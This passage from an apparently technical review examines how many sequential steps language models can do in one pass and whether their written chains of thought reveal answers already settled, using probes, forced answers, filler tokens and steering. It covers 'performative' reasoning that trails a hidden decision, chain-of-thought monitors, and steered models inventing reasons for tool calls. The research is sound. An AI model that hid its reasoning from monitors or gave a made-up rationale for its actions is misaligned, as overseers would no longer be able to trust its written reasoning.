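|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours | 1 minute |
| All 31 and ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
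| Without the saturated ones | 9 minutes | Not reported |

Their own estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, which they note agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. But the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary questions. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the typical result is more than an hour, and with twenty it can be as low as 13 minutes.

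The 80% horizon barely changes, because the fitted curve is so flat. On such a curve,

$$t_{80} = 4^{1/s}\, t_{50}.$$

For the real benchmarks alone, $s$ is about $-0.28$, so the question length, in human time, at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is only about 1/150 of its 50% horizon. Even with a 50% horizon of hours, it therefore often fails on questions that take people a few minutes.

Differences between tasks are just as large, so a single overall number is not very informative. Among the benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a task that involves judging an AI agent's actions. People probably spend a lot of their time on such judging tasks reading, which attention can do in parallel. The median was only two to three minutes, but it leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra did best.

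The scores themselves leave less room for such choices:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of this kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra had a different prompt, which told it to answer from immediate recall, and it had one attempt per question where GPT-5.5 had eight. These differences are unlikely to explain gains of more than 50 points. The small gains on Sudoku and KenKen are consistent with a limit on sequential work, since solving one square often depends on solving others first. They could also reflect limited training on these puzzles.

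Press reports also describe Astra as a *looped transformer*, an unusual architecture that runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. A block of 32 layers that runs twice has the depth of 64 layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but GPT-4's depth is not public. Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra might be two or three times as deep as they were.

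On tasks that allow merging, such as the cups, doubling a model's depth can increase the length it can handle by much more than a factor of two, so a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would not rule out large gains. The effect of the limit would also depend on how OpenAI counts depth. If the early loops at one token could use what the late loops computed at previous tokens, opaque paths could grow with the length of the text, as they do in a recurrent network, even with few loops per token.

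### Recalling several facts in a row

Questions that chain facts together test sequential work more directly than the number of minutes a task takes a human. In 2026, Subramani wrote 24 multi-step questions and puzzles and had Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer them immediately. He ran each question at least 20 times per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run.

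Four of the questions share the same ending. The model has to identify the inventor after whom a city's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they describe the city:

| The city is | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
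| The same, on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Describing Ulm as Einstein's birthplace instead of naming it lowered Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though Astra very probably has this well-known fact stored. This looks like the *Frankenstein* problem on a longer chain, where a model has all the facts but runs out of layers to combine them. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance.

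Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol, when at least one of the facts is fairly rare. He describes the test as informal and gives no margins of error. Repeating a question 20 times also doesn't show how the models would do on other questions. Some questions may not require every step, because they have few plausible answers. One such question asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used for sake. Astra always got it right, even when the question described Japan by its flag, and Sol almost never did.

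Many of the questions that Astra failed would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes if human time measures the same thing in both cases. It makes more sense if difficulty for the model depends on how many steps must be done one after another. A competition problem can take a person half an hour because they try one approach at a time, but a model might try several at once. The model can do little in parallel when the question is about a physicist's birth city.

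The perfect score on chained lookups, which included chains of ten, is consistent with this because a model can merge neighbouring links in pairs when every link is in the prompt, as it can with cup moves. But to recall a fact from its weights, it usually has to identify the fact's subject first.

Subramani suspects that looping helps with this kind of question. A model may store the facts about a city in its early layers but identify the city only in a late one. Running the layers again gives it another chance to retrieve those facts, and the loop can carry over a whole vector rather than the single word a written token would carry. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they inserted a late result at an earlier layer. The idea is plausible, but neither Astra's architecture nor its size is public. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a generally more capable model, and Subramani's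 test cannot rule that out.

### Filler tokens in large models

If direct answering fails because a model runs out of layers, filler tokens should not help much, since they add no sequential steps. The first tests on large models mostly matched this expectation. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), a researcher at Redwood Research had models count to some number or recite part of the alphabet before answering. The prompt contained three worked examples in the same format.

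GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler on mathematics, and they often made mistakes in the counting. The GPT-3 models showed no gain on 13 reasoning tasks, whether the researcher measured the number of correct answers or the probability the models gave to the correct answer. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but nothing on continuing number sequences. Its results on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a clear trend.

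Later models have benefited more consistently. In December 2025 Greenblatt reported that filler tokens or repetitions of the question raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics from 45% to 51%. The tests of Astra in September 2026 added the numbers from 1 to $N$ after the question and compared the results on the same questions with and without them:

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Change with 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
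|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hashing | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Strategic scheming with numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The changes are in percentage points, corrected for guessing. In mathematics, 500 filler tokens removed about half of Astra's errors. The gains on science questions are small compared with their uncertainty. On the scheming task, short filler clearly lowered accuracy, so extra tokens can also distract a model or make it misread the task.

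In an ordinary transformer, the depth that filler adds is far too small to explain the gain in mathematics. By the formula for Gemma 3 1B, going from 500 to 1,000 tokens of text adds 8 rounds to about 4,440. Filler does add room for parallel work. For example, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a model could test a different divisor at each filler position and then pick the largest that works. It could also repeat an unreliable calculation at several positions and combine the results, or try several approaches to a competition problem. Any of these would fit the levelling-off between 500 and 1,000 tokens, since extra positions stop helping once the model has run out of things to try.

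Filler might also help a model use depth it already has. Merging intermediate results in pairs takes few layers but many positions, and a short question may not provide enough of them. With the extra positions, the model could reach a result within its existing layers that would otherwise have come too late. Repeating the question also lets every word of the second copy attend to the whole of the first, whereas the opening words of the first copy cannot attend to the words after them.

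Some of the gain may not come from computation. Readers of the 2023 article suggested that strange text before the answer might shift GPT-4 away from habits it had picked up in later training, and GPT-4 had already seen GSM8K material during training. Separating these explanations would require testing whether the vectors at the filler positions contain intermediate results and whether changing those vectors changes the answer. Astra's architecture is also uncertain, and in a network that passes hidden states along the text, filler does add sequential steps.

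Such gains, whatever their mechanism, lower the maximum share of questions that a model can get right only with a written chain. That maximum is $1 - b$, where $b$ is the model's accuracy without a chain. On competition mathematics, it was 61% for GPT-5.5. It is 23% for Astra, and about 11% when Astra is given 500 filler tokens in place of a chain.

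## What it means for an answer to be settled early

Comparing a model's scores with and without a chain of thought puts limits on how many answers depended on the writing, but it does not show when the model reached each answer. To find that out, researchers test models partway through the chain. When they report that an answer was already settled, they may be making any of four claims:

| At a given point, the answer is | if | Test |
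|---|---|---|
| *predictable* | a classifier can infer it from the model's internal vectors | Train a probe |
| *available* | the model gives it when it has to reply at once | Cut the chain off and force an answer |
| *stable* | the model would also give it at every later point | Repeat the test up to the end of the chain |
| *causal* | the model's state at that point brings about the final answer | Alter the state and see whether the final answer changes |

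None of these claims guarantees the one below it.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's internal vectors, or *activations*. To train one, researchers let a model answer many questions in full, record its activations at some point before the answer, and label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave. They then test the probe on new questions. For a yes-or-no answer, a simple probe computes

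$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is an activation vector, $w$ a list of learned weights, and $\hat{y}$ the estimated probability of "yes".

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses an even simpler version. It takes the average vector from questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", subtracts the average from those it went on to answer with "no", and uses the result as $w$. The more closely a new vector points in this direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The paper measures how well this predicts the answer with the *AUC*, the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

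In a long chain, a probe may need to read more than one token's vector to find the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as it answered exam questions with four options. Averaged over all positions in the chain, probes that read a single token's vector predicted the final answer 32% of the time. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each position and combines the vectors before classifying, reached 88%. The answer seems to be readable at only a minority of tokens.

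A probe that combines many vectors might do some of the reasoning itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it reached only 28% accuracy. But no probe can learn from random labels how to answer new questions, so this control gives the accuracy of guessing and does little to show whether the probe reasons.

### What a probe may pick up instead

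Training rewards a probe for using anything that correlates with the final answer. Before it reasons, a model may favor one option because the wording is familiar. If its reasoning often ends at the same option, the probe will often predict the final answer correctly from that initial preference.

The probe may also predict where the reasoning will lead. Suppose the question is whether cup A ends up in position 1, where it started. This is more likely after a very short list of moves than after a long one, so a probe could do better than guessing by using the list's length, before the model has tracked any cups.

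Another possibility is that the probe detects the option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using an artificial reasoning task with several named candidates. They took activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. On this task, a probe could not identify the final answer 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but identified it 86% of the time one token before.

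The result reversed in a follow-up with Qwen3-8B on exam questions. Probes predicted the final answer at 63 percentage points above the baseline and the next option at 23. They could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe named the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and position, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference explained the reversal.

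A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. On the artificial task, Han and colleagues added a weak signal for the right candidate to the activations, and the second probe's accuracy rose from 22% to 32%. So the probe could have detected a signal of that form and strength, but it might miss an answer that the model represents differently. In other runs, the probes did not learn reliably, so those runs don't show what the activations contained.

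### Predicting success instead of an answer

Some probes predict only whether the model's answer will be correct, not what the answer will be. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B attempt 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.84.

The probe gives the same output, "probably right", whether the solution is 12 or 7/5, so this result does not mean the model had an answer after four tokens. A student can likewise tell that an exercise is manageable before working it out.

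Much of the signal may come from problem difficulty. The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a classifier that knew only which group a problem came from would reach an AUC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than group membership, but finer differences in difficulty could explain that. David also limited each solution to 512 tokens, and 566 solutions reached that length. If solutions cut off before their answer counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which solutions would exceed the limit.

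### Forcing an answer

Asking the model directly avoids the question of what a probe has learned. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They truncated each chain after each sentence in turn and asked the model for the "single, most likely answer". They also started the reply for it, up to the bracket before the letter, so that it had to produce the letter at once.

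If $a_k$ is the forced answer after $k$ sentences and $a_n$ the answer after the whole chain, the result of interest is the match rate

$$m_k = \Pr(a_k = a_n).$$

Lanham and colleagues cut the chain short at different points and plotted how often the model's answer stayed the same against the share of the chain it had seen. They then measured the area above the curve, which is zero if cutting the chain never changes the answer. The area was 0.02 for easy science questions and 0.44 for algebra word problems, where the chain changed more than 60% of the answers.

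A chain of thought can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the area was 0.26, the second largest of the eight, but the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point. It must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

An unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that the weights of larger models may contain the knowledge in the chain, so these models could reach the same answer with or without the written steps.

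Guessing also produces matches. With four equally common options, a blind guess agrees with the final answer 25% of the time. If the model can already give its final answer on a share $s$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

$$m = s + \frac{1-s}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{4m-1}{3}.$$

A match rate of 40% would then mean that only 20% of the answers were really available. Repeating the test does not help if the model outputs B whenever its prediction is uncertain, because every question whose final answer is B will look settled from the start.

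Forcing an answer also lets the model do more work. Suppose a 32-layer model has written the rows for 540 of 600 cup moves and must now say whether cup A ends up in position 1. A known construction lets a model of that depth combine the last row it wrote with the 60 remaining moves in a single pass. A model using this construction would answer correctly even if it had computed nothing about the final row before the interruption. Forced answers therefore show what a model can work out with one more pass, which may be more than it had already worked out.

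The words of the request also add room for parallel computation, as filler tokens do. Boppana and colleagues keep this addition small by using a prompt for DeepSeek-R1 that ends the reasoning and opens an answer field. They then compare the probabilities of the four answer letters as the next token. Even so, they note that the forced answer can draw on all layers and a few extra forward passes, while each of their probes reads only one layer.

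Interrupting a model to force an answer can also make its answer look less settled than it is. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, a probe was much better than forced answers at predicting the final answer throughout the chain. Boppana and colleagues suspect that small models handle the sudden end of their reasoning badly.

Finally, a forced answer may be copied from the chain's text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a finished chain tend to take the answer from its text instead of following the steps again. A model forced to answer just after writing a provisional result might therefore repeat that result, even if it would have gone on to correct it.

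### When a preference counts as stable

An answer available at one point in the chain can later disappear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as committed only once the model gives it correctly at one cut and at every later one. The forced answers changed a good deal and usually became stably correct only near the end of the chain. Boppana and colleagues describe a similar reversal in DeepSeek-R1, using a probe rather than forced answers. When the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reached 90%. Later in the chain, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

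One might test for stability by letting the model continue from some point and checking that it ends with the same answer. This fails if the model always writes its most probable token, because it will then write exactly the same text again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the model's probabilities instead. They choose a set of wordings for each possible answer and calculate how likely the model is to write each of them next. A wording $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ gets the score

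$$S(y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{text so far},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The score of an answer $a$ combines all its wordings $\Sigma(a)$, and the difference between the two answers gives the model's preference:

$$S(a) = \log \sum_{y \in \Sigma(a)} e^{S(y)}, \qquad \delta = S(\text{yes}) - S(\text{no}).$$

Suppose two wordings of "yes" have probabilities of 6% and 2%, and the only wording of "no" has 1%. Then "yes" is eight times as likely as "no", so $\delta = \ln 8 \approx 2.1$. If these were the only possible continuations, the model would output "yes" 89% of the time.

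The *commitment time* is the first point before the answer appears in the text that meets three conditions:

- The preferred answer is the one the model finally gives.
- The preference is at least 2 in size, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.
- The preferred answer stays the same until the model writes it.

The preference may weaken later but must not reverse, so nobody can identify the commitment time until the answer has appeared.

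In the main test, Qwen3-4B had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even and give its verdict on the last of five lines. The verdict came after 43 tokens on average, and the model's preference for one answer had become stable about 17 tokens earlier. When the model compared two sums instead, its preference became stable about 31 tokens before the verdict. In eight of these comparisons, the model settled early on the wrong answer.

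Zhang and colleagues do not claim to measure what the model believes, since $\delta$ depends on the wordings they chose. They also do not claim that the text after the commitment time has no effect or misrepresents the model's reasoning, or that they have found the cause of the answer. When they altered the model's activations, $\delta$ shifted slightly, but the preferred answer rarely changed, and the final answer did not change reliably.

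An answer can also be stable without the early state causing it. Consider again a model that outputs "no" by default when forced to answer immediately whether cup A ends up in position 1, and suppose that it otherwise takes its answer from the last row it has written. If cup A ends up in position 3, the model answers "no" wherever its reasoning is cut off, but its final "no" still comes from the last row.

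### Changing the early state

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Probes trained on activations from before the first reasoning token predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning, then nearly perfect by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end agreed more than 80% of the time. To test whether such activations cause the choice, researchers intervene in them.

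The researchers then computed the average activation vector before reasoning for cases where the model went on to call a tool, $\mu_+$, and for cases where it did not, $\mu_-$. *Steering* adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations $h$ at one layer:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one away from it. The outcome is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the model's choice changes. At the strongest settings, with 100 cases for each combination, it was:

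| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report an overall range of 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on the disturbance.

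When steering caused a tool call, the models often made up reasons for it. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

These results show that the direction found before reasoning can influence the choice, but not that the state before reasoning determines it. The researchers applied the steering while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the steering could have acted on the reasoning or on the choice itself. A stricter test would alter only the state before the first reasoning token.

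The results without reasoning also suggest that the written text matters. On When2Call, the strongest steering suppressed 49% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls with reasoning on but only 18% with it off, and it induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning on but only 29% with it off. If the model had fixed its choice before reasoning and the reasoning were idle, one would expect similar rates in both conditions. But a longer text also gives the steering more tokens to act on, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

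An intervention can change what a model writes next without changing its final answer. In an exploratory test on their artificial task, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

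### Choosing an action and solving a problem

Whether to call a tool is often clear from the prompt. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and the BFCL test includes both requests that fit an available tool and requests that fit none. Attention can compare a request with every listed tool in parallel, so the comparison takes few sequential steps. The theory of serial computation would therefore predict an early choice here, and such a choice does not show that a model can solve a long problem before writing. For example, a model may select a calculator from the start without having computed the result.

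Cox and colleagues come closer to problem solving, because they probed and steered yes-or-no answers in five models that had no special training in reasoning. Before the chain began, probes predicted the models' judgements about whether a statement contained an anachronism almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.98. The probe directions for this task corresponded to general concepts such as "impossible". On logical deduction, the AUCs were only 0.69 to 0.88. A chain also helped most on this task, for example raising the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

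Steering often reversed the models' answers, and it worked better than random vectors of the same size. But Cox and colleagues steered at every written token, including those of the answer, and acknowledge that this may have partly influenced the choice of the last word directly. The method had little success on a model trained to reason.

Their tests without steering show that an early answer can also be open to revision. Replacing the chain with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the chain. On the anachronism questions, however, replacing it with a misleading chain changed more than half of every model's answers.

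Not every action is predictable early, either. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that can act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision only slightly better (AUC 0.64 to 0.68) than a classifier that saw only the text (0.63). At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. An action, like an answer, can depend on a long calculation, such as when a model should raise an alarm only if a set of accounts fails to balance.

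## When answers settle on easy and hard questions

If models write a chain of thought because one pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, their answers should be available early on questions that need few steps and late on questions that need many. In 2026, researchers tracked models' answers throughout their chains of thought on questions ranging from simple recall to competition mathematics.

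### Recall questions and graduate-level science

Boppana and colleagues compared how DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, many of which take several steps. At each point in the chain, the researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer separately with a probe, a forced answer and a *monitor*. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the question and the text so far. They instructed it to look for signs of a preference without solving the question, and to abstain if it found none.

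On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose at intervals of 5% of the chain. They then averaged the difference in slope between the monitor and each of the other two methods:

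| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose forced answers improve steadily from 80% to 100% over a chain while the monitor improves from 20% to 100%. Their slopes are 0.2 and 0.8 per chain, a gap of 0.6. A large gap suggests that the text only gradually revealed an answer that was available much earlier. Boppana and colleagues call such writing *performative* and the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond genuine.

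A small gap in slope is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only means that the methods improved at about the same rate. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a gap of zero. Some of R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond do seem to have been available at the start, when the probe, the forced answer or both were right on about 60% of questions. Two independent guesses among four options would include the right one only 44% of the time.

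Most chains open by restating the question or going through the options, and a monitor that must not solve the question itself has to abstain there. The gap therefore depends partly on how late a model states its preference, which is a matter of writing style.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, which could make answers on the harder set look less predictable than they were. This cannot explain the result for R1, because forced answers need no training and show the same contrast. For GPT-OSS, the probe may have transferred badly, since the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed on GPQA-Diamond.

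The contrast between the two sets is also much weaker in GPT-OSS. R1's gap between probe and monitor is 35 times as large on MMLU-Redux as on GPQA-Diamond, but GPT-OSS's is only about twice as large. Boppana and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and GPT-OSS wrote shorter chains, which makes its slopes less certain. The two sets differ in the kind of thinking they require as well as in difficulty, so the comparison alone does not show which difference matters.

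### The same questions with smaller models

Boppana and colleagues could hold the questions fixed by testing models of different sizes. They repeated the experiment on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models trained on R1's output. Averaged over the whole chain, the best probe predicted the final answer this often:

| Parameters | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55% |
| 7 billion | 64% |
| 14 billion | 72% |
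| 32 billion | 73% |
| 671 billion (R1 itself) | 88% |

The probe's accuracy for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while for R1 it was high almost from the beginning.

R1's answers were predictable much earlier than the 32-billion-parameter model's, probably because R1 stores more of the facts. Extra depth is unlikely to be the main reason, since R1 has 61 layers and the 32-billion-parameter model has 64. However, the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed at most layers, possibly because training was unstable. Boppana and colleagues also left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was so hard for the small models that they tended to choose the same option.

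### How often the answer changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of a chain of thought and recorded each time the answer changed. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 20B at two reasoning-effort settings. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

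These averages combine four very different tasks:

| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, all six set-ups | Accuracy Qwen3-4B loses without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | 98% | 87–99% | None measurable |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 50–68% | 15 points |
| Write a search query | 54% | 54–88% | Not applicable |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19% | 8–31% | 60 points |

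On the mathematics problems, the answer changed at least once in four cases out of five, and Qwen3-4B solved at least 60% of the problems with its chain of thought but not without it. Across all tasks, only 32% of answers changed, partly because 1,000 of the 3,500 examples were about choosing a tool. Without those examples, the share is 51% when the other tasks are weighted by their number of examples.

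The overall figure also seems to rely on smoothing. Forced answers often flickered, switching to another option for a sentence or two and then back. Datta and colleagues therefore produced smoothed results, in which a new answer counts only after the model has given it for several sentences in a row. Weighted by examples, the four tasks together give 31% with smoothing and 37% without. An average of about 756 tokens follow the last change with smoothing, close to the reported 760, but only 549 without. Smoothing is reasonable if the flickers are noise, but some may occur when the model is seriously considering an alternative.

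Some constant answers may be blind guesses that the model never changed. Correcting for guesses among four options would lower the share of multiple-choice questions with a constant answer from 59% to about 45%. The answer changed on the other 41% of these questions, but the chain raised accuracy by only 15 points, so not every change corrected a wrong answer.

Datta and colleagues also tested three harder sets: Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), GPQA-Diamond, and the 2026 AIME (a mathematics competition for school students).

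| Questions | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | The same, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 39% | 50% | 67% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 36% | 46% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 73% | 27% | 16% | 33% |

They conclude that early decisions persist on hard questions, since 32–67% of the tokens came after the last change in the answer. Those figures are smoothed. Without smoothing, the range is 16–50%.

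The order of the three sets is more informative. The model's answers were most stable on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 5% of them were right. There, 39% of its answers were unchanged, so at least 34% were both unchanged and wrong. On the AIME, where it solved most of the problems, its answers settled latest by this test, though these figures are rough because the AIME has only 30 problems a year. A chain of thought cannot do much for a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question, so its first guess tends to stay the same. The model's answers changed latest on hard problems that it could solve by calculating step by step.

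### One sentence that carries the shift

Averages like these do not show whether a single chain approaches its answer gradually or suddenly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied this with GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, using MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

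$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i.$$

They kept only chains that had clearly helped, dropping any whose question the model could answer correctly without the chain and any that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The models therefore needed written steps on every question in the sample, as judged by whether they could answer it correctly without them.

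Every chain has a largest increase in confidence, so a boundary exists by definition, but the definition doesn't require the increase to be as concentrated as it was. In GPT-OSS 20B's chains on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most confidence values lay near either the starting level or the final one. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway point between those levels in all the chains evaluated. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma, depending on the question set, and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

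Serial computation would also produce a sudden rise. A model tracking 600 cup moves might be able to merge the last 60 in one pass. It would have to guess if it had to answer after move 500, but it could answer correctly from move 540 on. The boundary would then fall at move 540, before the model had finished the calculation.

Some forced answers may have involved more computation than one forward pass allows. The model had up to 64 tokens for its answer, and Scalena and colleagues mention an AIME problem on which Gemma wrote its final answer as a sum, 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. If Gemma also did this when its chain was cut short, it finished the calculation in the answer itself. The software that compared answers could also recognise equivalent expressions, so an unfinished sum might have counted as a match. This could make Gemma's boundary look earlier than it was, but the paper does not report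 how often it happened.

The confidence measure covers only the first token of the answer, which for Qwen3-14B is the first digit of a number. Confidence can therefore be high for the 4 in 49 while the 9 is still uncertain. To limit this problem, Scalena and colleagues discarded a chain if, at any cut, a different answer began with the same token. That removed about 9% of chains overall, but 57% of Gemma's 90 chains on the AIME.

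Before the boundary, models often gave other answers with some confidence and later dropped them. GPT-OSS 20B's chains on MATH-500 averaged 688 tokens when they contained such a guess, compared with 306 when they didn't. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly produced the same wrong guesses, so these guesses probably arise from the problem itself. They may be tempting mistakes, or intermediate results that the model reports because it has nothing better yet.

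### Corrupting the text on either side

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has no influence on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains on the AIME by adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and changed numbers only after the boundary. In the other, they deleted everything after the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining text. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer matched the original.

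| Share of numbers altered | Answers kept, text before the boundary altered | Answers kept, text after the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering the earlier text did far more damage than altering the later text. But when half the numbers in the later text were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, even though everything up to the boundary was intact. The later text was idle in the sense that removing it didn't change the answer in any chain in this experiment, but altering it could still change the answer.

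The model may have copied a wrong number, since the later text usually repeats the result. If the last line reads "so the answer is 73" instead of 70, the model may write 73. This would show that an error in the later text can change the model's answer, but not that the model needed that text to reach the right answer.

The two conditions are also hard to compare. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they also removed the later text, from which the model might have recovered the answer. When they altered the later text, the model could still use the intact derivation before it. The earlier text also includes the boundary sentence, which probably often contains the answer or the last number needed for it, so copying may account for some of the damage from altering it too.

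A simple model fits both columns fairly well. If two numbers matter before the boundary and both must be intact, the answer would survive in 64% of cases at the lower rate of corruption and 25% at the higher. If two numbers also matter after the boundary but one intact copy is enough, it would survive in 96% and 75% of cases. With only two measurements per condition, many other explanations would fit as well. Still, we would expect this pattern if each earlier number feeds into the next step while the later text repeats the same results.

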